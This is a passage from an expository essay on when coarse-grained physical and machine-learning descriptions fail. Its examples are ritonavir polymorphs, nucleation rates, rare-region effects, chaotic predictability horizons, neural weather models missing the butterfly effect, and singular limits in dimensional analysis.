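After that, chemists could not make Form I in any laboratory that Form II had reached. Some speculated that a visitor who had been near Form II could cause the change. *Disappearing Polymorphs Revisited* also mentions contaminants that enable Form II to form, so an impurity may have acted like the dust grain.

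Form II had always been more stable than Form I. *Predicting the ritonavir crisis by revisiting the polymorph landscape* puts its free energy about 2 to 3 kJ/mol lower at room temperature, or roughly one kT per molecule, which makes it two to three times less soluble than Form I. All 240 good batches were therefore at risk. Anyone who knew of Form II could have inferred this from its free energy, but could not have predicted which batch would fail first. *Influence of Solvent Selection on the Crystallizability and Polymorphic Selectivity* describes Form II as slow to nucleate and reports that attempts to keep manufacturing Form I failed.

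Abbott temporarily withdrew the capsules and sold the drug as a liquid. It later reformulated the capsule around the new crystal, according to The Pink Sheet's *Norvir*. Sacchi, Wright and colleagues (2024), in *Crystal size, shape, and conformational changes drive both the disappearance and reappearance*, recovered Form I by grinding ritonavir in a ball mill under controlled conditions. Grinding reverses the order of stability of the two forms. They attribute this to the size and shape of the crystals and to changes in the shape of the molecule. In crystals of a few nanometres, the surface contributes a large share of the free energy, so the form that is more stable in bulk need not be more stable in the mill.

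### Predicted and measured rates

The barrier is proportional to γ³ and the rate depends exponentially on the barrier, so a small error in γ causes a large error in the predicted rate. If γ is 10 per cent too high, a barrier of 53 kT rises by about 17 kT and the predicted rate falls by a factor of about 40 million. *Classical nucleation theory of ice nucleation* (2020) reports that γ for ice depends strongly on temperature, that published accounts of this dependence differ, and that many calculations use the value at the melting point.

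*Homogeneous Ice Nucleation Rate in Water Droplets* (2020) instead took γ from simulated ice crystals of critical size in supercooled water. The resulting rates agree well with measurements on droplets. This agreement supports the form of the theory, but it's a weaker test than if γ had been measured separately, because a fitted γ can compensate for errors in the theory's other assumptions.

#### Hard spheres

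Colloidal hard spheres should be the easiest test. They are plastic beads in a liquid, at most a few micrometres wide, that affect one another almost only by taking up space. They start to crystallize when they fill more than about 49 per cent of the volume. According to *Colloidal Hard Spheres*, the simulated nucleation rate rises by 15 orders of magnitude between volume fractions of 0.52 and 0.55, while the measured rate rises by five at most. The two rates agree in dense suspensions, but in less dense ones crystals form up to ten billion times faster in experiments than in simulations.

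The simulations were an obvious possible source of the disagreement with experiment. At low density an ordinary simulation would take too long to produce a nucleus, so researchers bias the simulated fluid towards crystallizing, much as Cramér's weight makes an unlikely share of heads typical, and then correct for the bias. Gispen and Dijkstra (2023), in *Brute-force nucleation rates of hard spheres compared with rare-event methods*, checked these methods by simulating 20,000 nearly hard spheres without any bias, at volume fractions down to 0.528, where the barrier is about 28 kT. Their rates agreed closely with two of the methods, one of which relies on classical nucleation theory. At the lowest density they saw only three nuclei form, which determines the rate to within a factor of about five. The largest disagreement with experiment is at even lower densities, where nobody can check the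 methods in this way.

Variation in bead size, leftover electric charge and the flow of the liquid between beads do not explain why the measured rates change so little with density. Beads that sink do crystallize faster than beads that float, but the best estimate of this effect accounts for about five orders of magnitude of the gap between measured and simulated rates. An error in the volume fraction could explain more. *Crystal Nucleation in Liquids* (2016) put the typical error at 0.004 and its effect on the rate at about one order of magnitude. In the range that Gispen and Dijkstra simulated, the rate changes so steeply with volume fraction that the same error shifts it by more than two orders of magnitude. An error of 0.01 would remove most of the gap, but it is unclear why experimenters would all have erred in the same direction.

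*Heterogeneous versus homogeneous crystal nucleation in hard spheres* (2021) proposes that many of the crystals started on the walls of the container. *Colloidal Hard Spheres* objects that experimenters measured at the centre of the container and would have noticed large iridescent crystals drifting in from the walls.

Wöhler and Schilling (2022), in *Hard sphere crystal nucleation rates*, argue that the experimenters counted crystal domains rather than nuclei. In their simulations, a growing crystal keeps starting new domains with different orientations on its surface. Light scattering measures the size of these domains, so one nucleus can be counted as many. They calculate that the rate at which domains appear depends mainly on the fourth root of the nucleation rate J. A change of fifteen orders of magnitude in J would then change the experimental signal by about four, close to the five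 that experimenters see. This correction closes the gap between simulation and experiment. However, they estimated how fast new domains start by inspecting snapshots, and used one value at all densities.

Kürten, Castagnède and colleagues (2025), in *The Free-Energy Barrier of Precritical Nuclei in Hard Spheres*, located beads under a microscope and counted clusters too small to be critical, which are common enough to observe. They also fixed the volume fraction to within 0.0025. The clusters' free energies matched simulation at volume fractions from 0.495 to 0.520, where the old measurements disagree most. At 0.53 and above they differed by about 1 kT, which would change the rate by a factor of less than three. The experiment did not reach the top of the barrier, and Kürten and colleagues think it is still unclear whether the miscounting of domains can explain the whole gap. The evidence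 now favours the simulations over the older light-scattering rates, but nobody has shown which error produced those rates. Kürten and colleagues also call the comparison between prediction and experiment for water "spectacularly bad", so the good agreement for ice droplets is not typical of the field.

### The stable phase and the time it takes to appear

Averaged free energies reliably show which phase is stable, and how much of it there will be in the end. At a volume fraction of 0.5325, they imply that about 80 per cent of a hard-sphere sample should eventually be crystal. The wait is another matter. Zia (2026), in *Reply to Smallenburg*, estimates it for two million beads 200 nanometres wide:

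| Volume fraction | Mean wait for one nucleus |
|---|---|
| 0.535 | 1.5 seconds |
| 0.530 | 2.9 hours |
| 0.525 | 2.3 years |
| 0.520 | 16,000 years |

If the light-scattering rates were right and the true rate at 0.520 were ten billion times higher, the last wait would be less than a minute. Zia's table extends a straight line to get the waits at lower densities. Those waits are probably too short, because Δg vanishes at the freezing point, which makes the barrier there infinite.

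Zia was replying to *Comment on "The elusive fluid-and-crystal coexistence state"* (Smallenburg, 2026), which disputed an estimate by Zia's group that a simulation would need 317 million years to produce a lasting mixture of fluid and crystal. Smallenburg produced such mixtures with ordinary simulations at a density of 0.5325, though Zia notes that only 19 of his 100 runs there crystallized. The two sides studied different densities, and both results are consistent with a nucleation rate that changes so steeply with density.

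The waiting times of identical samples follow an exponential distribution, as in radioactive decay, so their standard deviation equals their mean. Wöhler and Schilling confirmed this in 500 simulated samples, 219 of which crystallized. Even knowing J exactly would therefore not let us predict when a particular small sample will change.

In a large sample the timing becomes predictable again. If crystals grow outwards at a speed c, the transformed fraction of a large sample after a time t is 1 − exp(−(π/3) c³ J t⁴). Crystals meet after a time of about (c³J)^(−1/4), when they are about (c/J)^(1/4) wide. A sample much wider than this contains many nuclei, so its transformed fraction is self-averaging. In a much smaller sample, the first nucleus usually grows to fill the sample. An error in J matters less in the large sample, because a 10,000-fold error changes the time only tenfold. If the barrier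 is only a few kT, as in hard spheres above a volume fraction of about 0.54, nucleation is no longer rare and the whole sample transforms without a long wait.

### Rare regions frozen into a material

Thermal fluctuations are temporary but keep recurring, so a pure sample will eventually produce a critical nucleus. In a disordered material, rare departures from the average can be permanent. For example, removing the spins from a randomly chosen fraction p of the sites in an Ising magnet lowers its critical temperature. Between this lowered temperature and the perfect magnet's critical temperature, the sample as a whole is paramagnetic, but a region that happens to have no missing spins behaves like a piece of the perfect magnet, and its spins align.

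If each site is empty with probability p, independently of the others, a given block of N sites has no empty sites with probability (1 − p)^N, which equals e^(−aN) with a = −ln(1 − p). If 10 per cent of the sites are empty, a is 0.105. A block of 5 × 5 × 5 sites has no empty sites about twice in a million cases, and a block of 10 × 10 × 10 about once in 10⁴⁶. In a sample of 10²³ sites, the largest block with no empty sites is about eight sites wide. The number of sites in it grows only with the logarithm of the sample's size, as does the length of the longest crack in a Duxbury-Leath-Beale material.

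These rare regions matter only if their effect grows with size fast enough to offset their rarity. A block of N aligned spins adds at most about N² to the susceptibility. Because N² grows far more slowly than the block's probability, e^(−aN), falls, large blocks contribute almost nothing in a classical magnet in equilibrium. They leave only a very weak irregularity in the free energy, called a Griffiths singularity after Robert Griffiths (not the Griffith of the crack formula).

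Rare regions have a much stronger effect on quantum magnets near zero temperature, where quantum fluctuations rather than heat disorder the spins. In the standard model of such a magnet, the susceptibility of a perfect block grows exponentially with its volume N, as e^(bN). The density of these blocks falls as e^(−aN), so blocks of size N contribute about e^((b−a)N) in total. If b is greater than a, the largest and rarest blocks dominate, and the average susceptibility diverges although most of the material is still disordered. *Phases and phase transitions in disordered quantum systems* (2013) describes these quantum singularities as power laws, much stronger than the classical ones.

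Vojta, in *Rare region effects at classical, quantum, and non-equilibrium phase transitions*, classifies such cases by the effective dimension of the rare regions, which determines whether a region can order on its own. A compact block has too few spins for a true phase transition. But if the disorder varies only from one atomic plane to the next, a rare region is a slab that extends through the whole sample. A two-dimensional Ising layer can order by itself, so each slab orders at its own temperature. The magnet then has no single critical temperature, and its magnetization builds up gradually as it cools.

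## Chaotic sensitivity and the limits of prediction

A supercooled droplet stays liquid through many small fluctuations because only a rare, large one gets past the nucleation barrier. A chaotic system has no such barrier, and any difference between two starting states, however small, grows until the states are no more alike than two picked at random. Even a deterministic system, whose present state fixes its whole future, can therefore be unpredictable to anyone who knows that state only approximately.

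### The Lyapunov exponent and the horizon

One simple chaotic system repeatedly doubles a number between 0 and 1 and drops any whole part. In binary, each step moves the digits one place to the left and drops the digit that crosses the point, so 0.0110 becomes 0.110. A forecaster who knows the first 20 binary digits of the starting number knows it to within one millionth, but after 20 steps all of those digits have been dropped, and the forecaster cannot tell whether the value is above or below one half.

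The Lyapunov exponent λ is the average rate at which two nearly identical states move apart. A small initial difference d grows roughly as d·e^(λt), and in the doubling rule λ is ln 2, or 0.69 per step. If D is the largest error we can tolerate, the forecast is useful until d·e^(λT) reaches D, so the predictability horizon is

T = (1/λ) ln(D/d).

*How Far Can We Trust Chaos* (2025) uses this formula to compare forecasts of different chaotic systems. It measures time in units of the Lyapunov time, 1/λ, which is how long an error takes to grow by a factor of 2.72.

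Forecast length grows only logarithmically with measurement precision, so better measurements extend it very slowly. If errors double every two days, roughly the rate for large weather systems, the Lyapunov exponent λ is 0.35 per day.

| Initial error, relative to the tolerable error | Horizon |
|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 13 days |
| 1 in 100,000 | 33 days |
| 1 in 100 million | 53 days |

Each thousandfold reduction in d adds the same 20 days, the time the error takes to double ten times. Still, the horizon in this formula has no upper limit, so a forecaster who could make d small enough could predict as far ahead as desired.

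### Lorenz's 1963 model

The meteorologist Edward Lorenz studied a simplified model of convection, the motion of a fluid heated from below. It has only three variables. One measures how fast the fluid overturns, and the other two describe its temperature:

dx/dt = 10(y − x), dy/dt = x(28 − z) − y, dz/dt = xy − 8z/3.

The solution circulates one way for a while, then the other, and never settles into a repeating pattern. Its Lyapunov exponent is about 0.9 per unit of time, so a small error doubles in about 0.77 units.

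Lorenz connected the lack of repetition to the growth of errors. Because the system's variables stay within bounds, it eventually returns very close to an earlier state. If small differences stayed small, it would then follow its earlier course repeatedly. A system that never does so must amplify small differences. Lorenz (1982) applied this argument to the atmosphere, which is not completely periodic, but noted that the limit of forecasting cannot be determined from it. According to Lorenz (1975), the first ideas about how fast errors grow came from running very simple models on a computer.

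The name "butterfly effect" comes from a talk Lorenz gave nine years after his 1963 paper, with a title that mentioned a butterfly in Brazil and a tornado in Texas. According to *Classical and Quantum Chaos from Foundations to Holography* (2026), the session's convener, Philip Merilees, supplied the title while Lorenz was abroad. Lorenz himself had earlier used the image of a sea gull.

### A horizon that stays finite

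Lorenz (1969), in *The predictability of a flow which possesses many scales of motion*, proposed that some deterministic fluids with motions of many sizes cannot be distinguished by observation from systems that are not deterministic. He argued that such fluids can be predicted only up to a finite time limit, which reducing the initial error cannot extend. Palmer, Döring and Seregin (2014), in *The real butterfly effect*, reviewed the historical evidence and concluded that Lorenz was referring to this limit when he spoke of the butterfly, rather than to the ordinary sensitivity of his three-variable model.

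The ceiling exists because small eddies turn over faster than large ones. In three-dimensional turbulence, large eddies pass their energy to smaller ones at a constant rate ε per unit mass. An eddy of size ℓ and speed u has energy of about u² per unit mass and passes it on in about one turnover time, ℓ/u. So u³/ℓ is about ε at every size, which means the speed grows as ℓ^(1/3) and the turnover time as ℓ^(2/3). Halving an eddy's size multiplies its turnover time by 2^(−2/3), or about 0.63.

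Suppose that an error needs about one turnover time to spoil the eddies of one size and pass to eddies twice as large. If τ is the turnover time of the largest eddies, the climb from the smallest to the largest takes

τ (1 + 0.63 + 0.40 + 0.25 + …) = τ/(1 − 0.63) = 2.7 τ,

even if there are infinitely many sizes below. A forecaster who knows every eddy down to an eighth of the largest size has 2.03 turnover times before the error arrives. Knowing them down to a thousandth gives 2.68, and down to a millionth 2.70. The last thousandfold improvement adds 1 per cent, whereas in the doubling rule it would add ten steps. In terms of the formula for T, the error grows faster the smaller it is, so no single λ applies.

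The factor of 2.7 is rough, because a step need not take exactly one turnover time. The sum is finite because smaller eddies turn over faster. If speed were proportional to size, all eddies would take equally long to turn over, each further halving would add a full τ, and the horizon would again have no limit. Atmospheric motions are close to this second case on scales above about 400 kilometres. Below that, they are close to the first case, where smaller eddies turn over faster. Only about five doublings separate 400 kilometres from the largest weather patterns, so the total time is still finite.

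Lorenz used an equation for two-dimensional flow but emphasized results for an energy distribution typical of three-dimensional turbulence, which *A generalization of Lorenz's model for the predictability of flows* names as the main objection to his model. *Long range predictability of atmospheric flows* (2001) argues that in two-dimensional flow without viscosity, the interaction of many eddies can improve the predictability of the largest ones. Nobody has proved that the full equations of three-dimensional fluid flow have a finite prediction horizon, and *Quantum Reality, Complex Numbers and the Meteorological Butterfly Effect* links the question to one of the Clay Institute's million-dollar problems.

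Errors in large weather systems may also limit today's forecasts more than errors at the smallest scales do. Large systems hold most of the wind's energy, so even a small relative error in them can outweigh knowing nothing about small eddies. Durran and Gingrich (2014) examined simulations of two winter storms and found that the initial errors were greatest at the longest wavelengths. They suggest that such errors, more than errors spreading up from the smallest eddies, often limit forecasts of weather on scales of 10 to 1,000 kilometres.

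### Thermal noise in turbulent air

Random molecular motion, or thermal noise, disturbs every fluid, and no instrument can track it. Bandak, Mailybaev and colleagues (2024) asked in *Spontaneous stochasticity amplifies even thermal noise to the largest scales of turbulence* whether this noise alone could make turbulence unpredictable. Their example was the lowest kilometre of the atmosphere, with a wind speed of 3.4 metres per second. The dimensionless strength of thermal noise in the equations of motion is then 2.6 × 10⁻³⁹, which seems small enough to ignore.

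They could not simulate this air directly because its Reynolds number, which compares inertia with viscosity, is about 230 million, while the best simulations with thermal noise reach about 500. They used the Sabra model instead, which replaces the flow with a single complex velocity for each halving of eddy size and lets neighbouring sizes exchange energy. They started many runs from exactly the same state and varied only the random noise.

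The runs spread apart until the velocity at a given eddy size had a broad probability distribution. This distribution kept its shape as the Reynolds number rose from 6 million to 100 million and the noise became weaker, and it was the same for two different forms of noise. The spread was four to five orders of magnitude larger than the direct effect of the noise, so the eddies must have amplified the noise and passed it to larger eddies. When Bandak and colleagues switched off the noise, every run gave the same velocity.

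For eddies of size ℓ larger than about 10 centimetres, the noise took a time of 3.4 ε^(−1/3) ℓ^(2/3) to randomize them. With their value of ε, 0.04 m²/s³, this is 10 seconds for eddies of 1 metre, 3.6 minutes for 100 metres and 17 minutes for 1 kilometre. The time for 1 kilometre is 3.4 turnover times of the largest eddies, close to the 2.7 given by the simple sum.

This time does not depend on the strength of the noise unless the noise is extremely weak. Bandak and colleagues estimate the threshold as the exponential of minus the square root of the Reynolds number, which is about 10^−6,500 for this air. They call this spontaneous stochasticity, meaning that the outcome stays random even as the noise goes to zero and the Reynolds number to infinity. The Lyapunov exponents grow without bound in this limit, whereas in ordinary chaos they stay finite and weaker noise allows a longer forecast.

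The evidence comes from a model that represents eddies by size but not by position in space. The two starting states were also already rough down to the smallest eddies, whereas a smooth flow would first need time to become rough. Bandak and colleagues leave open whether real fluids behave this way.

### Weather and climate

Averages remain predictable in a chaotic system. Under the doubling rule, the binary digits of almost any starting number look like the results of coin tosses, so over 10,000 steps the sequence typically spends 50 per cent of its time above one half, give or take half a percentage point. Knowing the first 20 digits of the starting number isn't enough to predict the 10,000th value, but this average can be predicted without knowing any digits. The central limit theorem applies to the chaotic sequence much as it does to independent random variables.

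Climate is the distribution over many possible weather trajectories. Nobody can forecast the temperature in Paris on a given day next July, but July will almost certainly be warmer than January, because the Earth's tilt shifts the whole distribution. Greenhouse gases shift it too. A climate model therefore has to get the distribution and its response to such changes right, but it doesn't have to reproduce the weather of any particular day. Weather forecasters also use distributions. The European forecasting centre ECMWF starts 50 runs from slightly different estimates of the present state and estimates the uncertainty from their spread.

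Individual runs also differ in the turbulent flows of Bandak and colleagues, but the distribution over runs is predictable and is the same for different kinds of noise. Chaos therefore prevents a coarse-grained model from predicting a single trajectory beyond the horizon, but not from predicting statistics. The model must still include the effect of the discarded scales on the ones it keeps. Bandak and colleagues argue that this effect is partly random, and that even climate models with a resolution of 1 kilometre will therefore need random terms.

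### Error growth in neural weather models

Since about 2022, neural networks have rivalled the best physics-based weather models while using a tiny fraction of the computing power. Most of them learn from ERA5, a reconstruction of about 40 years of past weather that combines observations with a physics model on a grid of about 31 kilometres. Small errors grow fastest in storm clouds, most of which are smaller than a grid cell. The networks can therefore be used to test what a model learns about chaos from coarse-grained data.

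Selz and Craig (2023), in *Can Artificial Intelligence-Based Weather Prediction Models Simulate the Butterfly Effect?*, ran the first such test. They compared the network Pangu-Weather with ICON, a physics-based model, in sets of five forecasts from slightly different starting states, and measured the spread, which is the variance of the wind across the five forecasts. When the starting differences matched the real uncertainty about the state of the atmosphere, the two models roughly agreed. When the differences were a thousand times smaller, the spread in ICON grew explosively in the first hours. In Pangu it grew only threefold in three days, much as it had from the larger differences, and ended up five orders of magnitude below ICON's. Yet the two models' three-day wind forecasts were about equally accurate, so the usual accuracy score did not reveal the problem.

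Selz and Craig (2026), in *Can AI-Based Weather Prediction Models Simulate the Butterfly Effect?*, tested six networks of different designs. They defined the predictability time as the time until the spread reaches a quarter of its final level, and reduced the initial differences from 100 to 0.1 per cent of today's uncertainty. Reducing the differences to 10 per cent steadily lengthened the predictability time in the physics-based model ICON, as the logarithmic formula predicts. Further reductions helped less and less, and the predictability time levelled off at 12 to 13 days. Pangu and the much larger network Aurora followed the logarithmic formula down to the smallest differences, which implies that better measurements could extend forecasts indefinitely.

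Some of the other networks did show fast early growth and a limit, which was about 15 days for GraphCast. But their growth was spread evenly over the globe, whereas in ICON it followed the rain. Selz and Craig attribute the networks' fast growth to numerical noise, probably from rounding on graphics processors. Two networks, FourCastNet and NeuralGCM, no longer showed it when they ran on ordinary processors.

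Those networks were mostly built to give a single forecast. *Butterfly Effect and the Kinetic Energy Cascade* (Chen, Oskarsson and colleagues, 2026) examined four models that generate many possible forecasts by adding random numbers. In all four, errors moved to larger scales over time, as expected. The test of fast growth at small scales was less conclusive. At a scale of 400 kilometres, the spread between forecasts in three of the models was close to its maximum from the start, so it had little room to grow. Only the random version of NeuralGCM, which combines a physics-based core with a network for small-scale processes, started well below the maximum, and its spread did not grow towards it. The study used one starting date, 26 June 2021, which both studies by Selz and Craig also used.

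#### Why the networks miss it

Selz and Craig attribute this to the training data and the training objective. The errors in the records of past weather are about a thousand times larger than the smallest perturbations in their experiments. A network trained to minimize its average error against such records does best by predicting the average outcome over all the true states that its input could represent, so a tiny change in the input should barely alter its forecast.

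*Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past* (Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues, 2026) traces the failure to coarse-graining. The team trained 12 networks of identical design on different versions of the output of the Lorenz 96 system, a set of equations in which 8 slow variables interact with 256 fast ones. A network trained on only the slow variables, at long time steps, forecast them well and its errors grew slowly, but its Lyapunov exponent was about eight times smaller than the true one. A network trained on all the variables at the shortest time step had roughly the right exponent and showed error growth resembling the butterfly effect, but its forecasts were about seven times worse. All 12 networks minimized the same squared error, and the training data came from equations and had no observational error. This counts against either part of Selz and Craig's explanation being the main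 cause, although either could still contribute in real weather models.

The same trade-off appeared in Pangu, which has four separate networks with time steps of 1, 3, 6 and 24 hours. Forecasts with the 24-hour network stayed skilful for 9.3 days, but small differences grew slowly. Small differences grew fast with the 1-hour network, but skill lasted only 2.0 days. This result is harder to interpret because the 1-hour network must run 24 times to cover a day, which gives its own errors more chances to accumulate. The 1-hour network also produced more variation at the smallest scales than ERA5 contains, and its fastest growth did not always coincide with rain. The comparison is cleaner in the Lorenz 96 networks, where those given only the slow variables lacked the butterfly effect even at the shortest time step.

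Hassanzadeh and colleagues also trained networks to predict the past. A physics model fails badly when run backwards, because friction then amplifies small errors instead of damping them. But a network trained on ERA5 in reverse order remained skilful 6.5 days into the past, compared with 9.1 days into the future for its counterpart trained forwards. In Lorenz 96, networks could predict the past only if their training data were coarse. The coarse data had evidently lost much of the system's irreversibility and chaos.

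According to Hassanzadeh and colleagues, this loss helps explain why the networks forecast so well. One earlier estimate was that forecasting from past weather alone would require 10³⁰ years of records. The networks forecast well after training on 40, partly because they learn the average effect of small scales on large ones without the fast error growth that comes with representing the small scales. But their slow error growth does not make the atmosphere more predictable. Two forecasts from nearly identical starts may agree for weeks because the network is insensitive to the difference, and both may still be wrong.

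The defect probably matters little for daily forecasts. Selz and Craig note that the butterfly effect would dominate only if the initial uncertainty fell to about a tenth of its present level, though it may already matter in rare situations such as heavy thunderstorms over a continent. Coarse data can be enough to learn the statistics of an unchanging climate, but not necessarily how those statistics change. Hassanzadeh and colleagues cite networks that were trained on coarse-grained output from detailed climate simulations and closely reproduce key statistics of those simulations. They also cite simplified networks that lacked some of the system's variables and failed to reproduce its response to a change in external conditions.

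## When discarding detail is a mistake

A coarse description is adequate for an observable if the discarded detail is conditionally irrelevant, a condition James Woodward introduced in *Explanatory Autonomy* (2018). The detail D is conditionally irrelevant to the observable Y, given the coarse variables X, if no change in D that leaves X the same changes Y by more than the error we can tolerate. For example, the molecules of a gas determine its pressure, but rearranging them at a fixed temperature and volume does not change the pressure.

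Suppose two glass rods each have a million cracks. Every crack is 10 micrometres long, except for one in the second rod that is 1 millimetre long. The average crack length differs by only 0.01 per cent, and shortening the second rod's other cracks by about that percentage would make the averages equal. The rods are almost equally stiff, but by Griffith's formula the second has a tenth of the first's strength. Once the average crack length is known, the length of the longest crack barely helps to predict stiffness, but it is still needed to predict strength.

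Each of the four mechanisms violates the condition for some observables and not for others:

| Mechanism | Discarded detail | What it decides | What stays safe | What the failure looks like in data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerously irrelevant variable | A coupling that shrinks with scale, such as u in the five-dimensional magnet | Magnetization and free energy near the transition | Susceptibility and correlation length of an infinite magnet | The predicted power law is wrong, and the error grows as the transition gets closer |
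| Weakest link | The worst flaw | Breaking load | Stiffness | Larger parts are weaker, and equal parts differ widely |
| Rare fluctuation | The momentary arrangement of the molecules | When a small sample changes phase | Which phase is stable, and how much of it forms | Nothing happens for a long and unpredictable time, then the whole sample changes |
| Chaos | Digits of the starting state beyond the precision of measurement | The state at a late time | Long-run averages | Forecasts from nearly equal starts agree at first and later differ as much as random states |

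### Singular limits

A limit is singular if the behaviour at the limit differs from the behaviour on the way to it. *Singular Limits* (Berry, 2002) gives the example of a maggot in a bitten apple. The smaller the piece of maggot you find, the more you may have eaten, yet finding no maggot is the best case.

Newton's mechanics, by contrast, is a regular limit of special relativity. At 1 per cent of the speed of light, Newton's formula for kinetic energy is too low by 0.0075 per cent, and this error falls smoothly to zero with the speed. But Berry argues that limits in physics are usually singular. One of his examples is two torches shining on a wall. Their waves interfere, so in units of one torch's brightness the intensity at a point is 2 + 2 cos 2φ, where 2φ is the difference in phase. This gives a pattern of fringes in which the intensity varies between 0 and 4. For a wavelength of half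 a micrometre and beams that meet at 6 degrees, the fringes are about 5 micrometres apart. As the wavelength shrinks, the fringes get narrower but no fainter, so the intensity at a point does not converge. The average over any patch large enough to see is 2, which matches everyday experience.

The same limit is therefore singular for the intensity at a point but harmless for the visible brightness. Berry notes that a bridge engineer can rely on elasticity theory without knowing how the atoms are arranged. Philosophers such as Robert Batterman, in *The Devil in the Details* (2002), have cited singular limits as a reason to doubt that a coarser theory simply follows from a finer one. Berry suggests that part of that dispute is a matter of difficult mathematics.

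Dangerous irrelevance is a singular limit in this sense, since the magnetization diverges as u goes to zero. Ordinary chaos is milder, because better measurements can make the forecast for any fixed time as accurate as we like. The limit of zero measurement error is singular only if the forecast must hold forever.

Lorenz's finite horizon is more severe, because even a forecast for a fixed time stops improving as the initial error shrinks. This can happen when, for example, a particle moves away from zero at a speed equal to the cube root of its distance from zero, the same power that relates speed to size in turbulent eddies. A particle that starts at 0.001 reaches 0.557 after one unit of time. One that starts at a trillionth reaches 0.544, and one that starts at minus a trillionth reaches −0.544. If the speed were equal to the distance, the last two would be only about five trillionths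 apart after the same time.

Eyink and Goldenfeld (2025), in *Beyond chaos*, apply this to particles carried by a turbulent flow. As the Reynolds number grows without limit, the flow becomes so rough that a particle has many possible paths from one starting point, and vanishingly small noise randomly determines which one it takes. In a smooth flow, the particle's motion approaches a single path as the noise vanishes. Mathematicians have proved that this randomness occurs in a simplified model of turbulence, but not in the full equations of fluid flow. Real Reynolds numbers are finite, but Eyink and Goldenfeld describe a simple solvable model in which outcomes are already as random as in the infinite limit over a wide range of finite values.

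### Small quantities that never drop out

Dimensional analysis combines physical quantities into ratios without units. If one ratio, η, is tiny, the usual step is to drop it. Barenblatt and Goldenfeld, in *Does Fully-Developed Turbulence Exist?*, state that this assumes the result approaches a finite, non-zero value as η goes to zero, which they call complete similarity. In incomplete similarity there is no such value, and in the simplest case the result keeps varying as a power of η however small η becomes.

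Maruoka (2026), in *Why dimensional analysis works*, gives the example of a mound of groundwater that spreads through fissured rock. Let I be the initial amount of water and l the initial width of the mound. A number c, which depends on the rock's porosity, sets how much water the rock absorbs. If c = 0, the height of the mound at late times depends on I but not on l, and falls as t^(−1/3). If c = 0.5, Maruoka's formula makes the height proportional to

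√(I·l/t).

Doubling the initial width then raises the mound by 41 per cent at every late time, even after it has spread to a thousand times that width, because a narrow, steep mound loses more water to the rock early on and never regains it. Setting l to zero gives a height of zero, which is useless as an approximation. In *Complete and incomplete similarity*, Barenblatt (2003) describes it as surprising that the idealized problem, in which all the water starts at one point, has no solution once the rock absorbs any.

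Pipes provide a measured example. In the early 1930s Johann Nikuradse glued sand grains to the inside of pipes and measured the friction of the water. Goldenfeld and Shih (2016), in *Turbulence as a problem in non-equilibrium statistical mechanics*, summarize his data in one formula,

f = Re^(−1/4) · F((r/D) · Re^(3/4)),

where f is the friction factor, Re the Reynolds number, r the size of the grains, D the diameter of the pipe and F a single curve for all pipes. In smooth pipes f falls as Re^(−1/4). In rough ones it stops falling and settles at a value proportional to (r/D)^(1/3). Grains a tenth as large raise the Reynolds number at which this happens about 22-fold but do not prevent it. The formula rests on one set of experiments, which nobody has repeated in full.

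Viscosity behaves differently from roughness. The drag coefficient of a disc facing the flow stays almost constant over four decades of Reynolds number, so the value of the viscosity hardly matters in that range. Yet a smooth flow with no viscosity would dissipate no energy. G. I. Taylor made a similar point in 1915 when he argued that the wind loses momentum to the ground through the air's viscosity, at a rate that does not depend on the size of the viscosity. An experimenter who only halved or doubled the viscosity would conclude that it was irrelevant. So a limit can be singular even when similarity is complete. The variable u is a case of incomplete similarity, because the magnetization contains the factor z^(−1/2), which has no finite limit.

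### Extremes and rare events

Weakest-link failure and nucleation do not fit this pattern. The averages are correct, with no small parameter missing, but the breaking load depends on the extreme of a distribution, and the moment of freezing depends on one random event.

More averaging does not help either. The relative scatter in stiffness shrinks as a part grows, but in a Weibull material the relative scatter in strength is the same at every size. (Nucleation does involve a singular limit of its own. Without fluctuations a supercooled droplet would stay liquid for ever, and with any fluctuations at all it eventually freezes. But that concerns infinite time, and practical questions concern the next hour.)

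### The wrong-variables objection

One could say that these cases show only a bad choice of variables. The argument goes:

1. A coarse description fails for an observable only if it leaves out something that is not conditionally irrelevant to that observable.
2. Adding the missing detail repairs the description. Landau's formula with u gives the right magnetization, and Griffith's formula with the crack's length gives the right strength.
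3. The repaired description is still coarse, since it has one or two more variables and not billions.
4. So coarse-graining has not failed, and the only mistake was to keep the wrong variables.

The first premise only restates the condition for an adequate description. The second is true of u, of the crack, and of the groundwater, where one can replace the amount of water I with the product I·l and then ignore the initial width. *Similarity Learning with neural networks* (2024) notes more generally that whether similarity is complete depends partly on which quantities we choose as governing.

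For chaos, the second and third premises can't both be true. Each further step of the doubling rule requires another binary digit of the starting number, so forecasting a thousand steps takes a thousand digits. A droplet of pure water has no nucleus yet to include in the description, and only the positions and velocities of all the molecules could take the place of one. The sensible fix for the droplet is to change the observable and predict the distribution of outcomes. The third premise also leaves out the work of finding a crack. The crack's length is a single number, but someone has to search the whole part to find it, and inspectors missed a 12-millimetre crack in the Flight 232 disc.

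The main reply to the objection is that the repair requires knowing in advance which detail to keep. Modellers usually keep what is large and drop what is small, and the dangerous variable is small. A harmless variable can shrink just as fast as u, so the rate of shrinking does not show which one is dangerous.

A variable's past success is not a reliable guide either. Freeborn (2026), in *Certifying Learned Variables*, distinguishes an effective variable, whose relation to the outcome survives every change that ought not to matter, from a proxy, which has merely worked so far. An image classifier that recognizes wolves by the snow behind them relies on a proxy, and it fails when someone photographs a wolf indoors. To tell the two apart, Freeborn requires that we decide which changes ought not to matter without relying on the variable's successes. Otherwise we could excuse any failure by declaring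 afterwards that the change did matter.

A physical example is softness, a number that a machine-learning method computes from the positions of a particle's neighbours in a liquid turning into glass. In simulations, about 90 per cent of the particles that are about to move have positive softness. But no accepted theory specifies for which materials and temperatures this should hold, so Freeborn leaves open whether softness is an effective variable. He also cites Swain, Ridout and Nemenman, who tested the method on a model with known energy barriers. With realistic amounts of data, the method predicted the motion well but systematically underestimated the barriers.

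A model can fail because it leaves out a variable it needs, and theory often identifies which variables to keep. For magnets, physicists have known since Fisher to keep u. Where there is no such theory, as with glass and so far with most of what happens inside trained neural networks, people tend to discover the missing variable only after a failure.

### Tests for a claimed counterpart

A counterpart is a mechanism in a neural network that is the same as one in physics and does not merely resemble it. To claim one is to claim that somebody could reasonably have discarded a detail, that the detail nevertheless decided the outcome, and that it did so in a particular way. Each part of the claim needs its own evidence, which gives four tests:

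1. State the coarse-graining, including the variables it keeps and the observable they are supposed to predict.
2. Measure that the detail shrinks under this coarse-graining.
3. Change the detail while holding the coarse variables fixed, and check that the outcome changes.
4. Find the mechanism's signature in the data.

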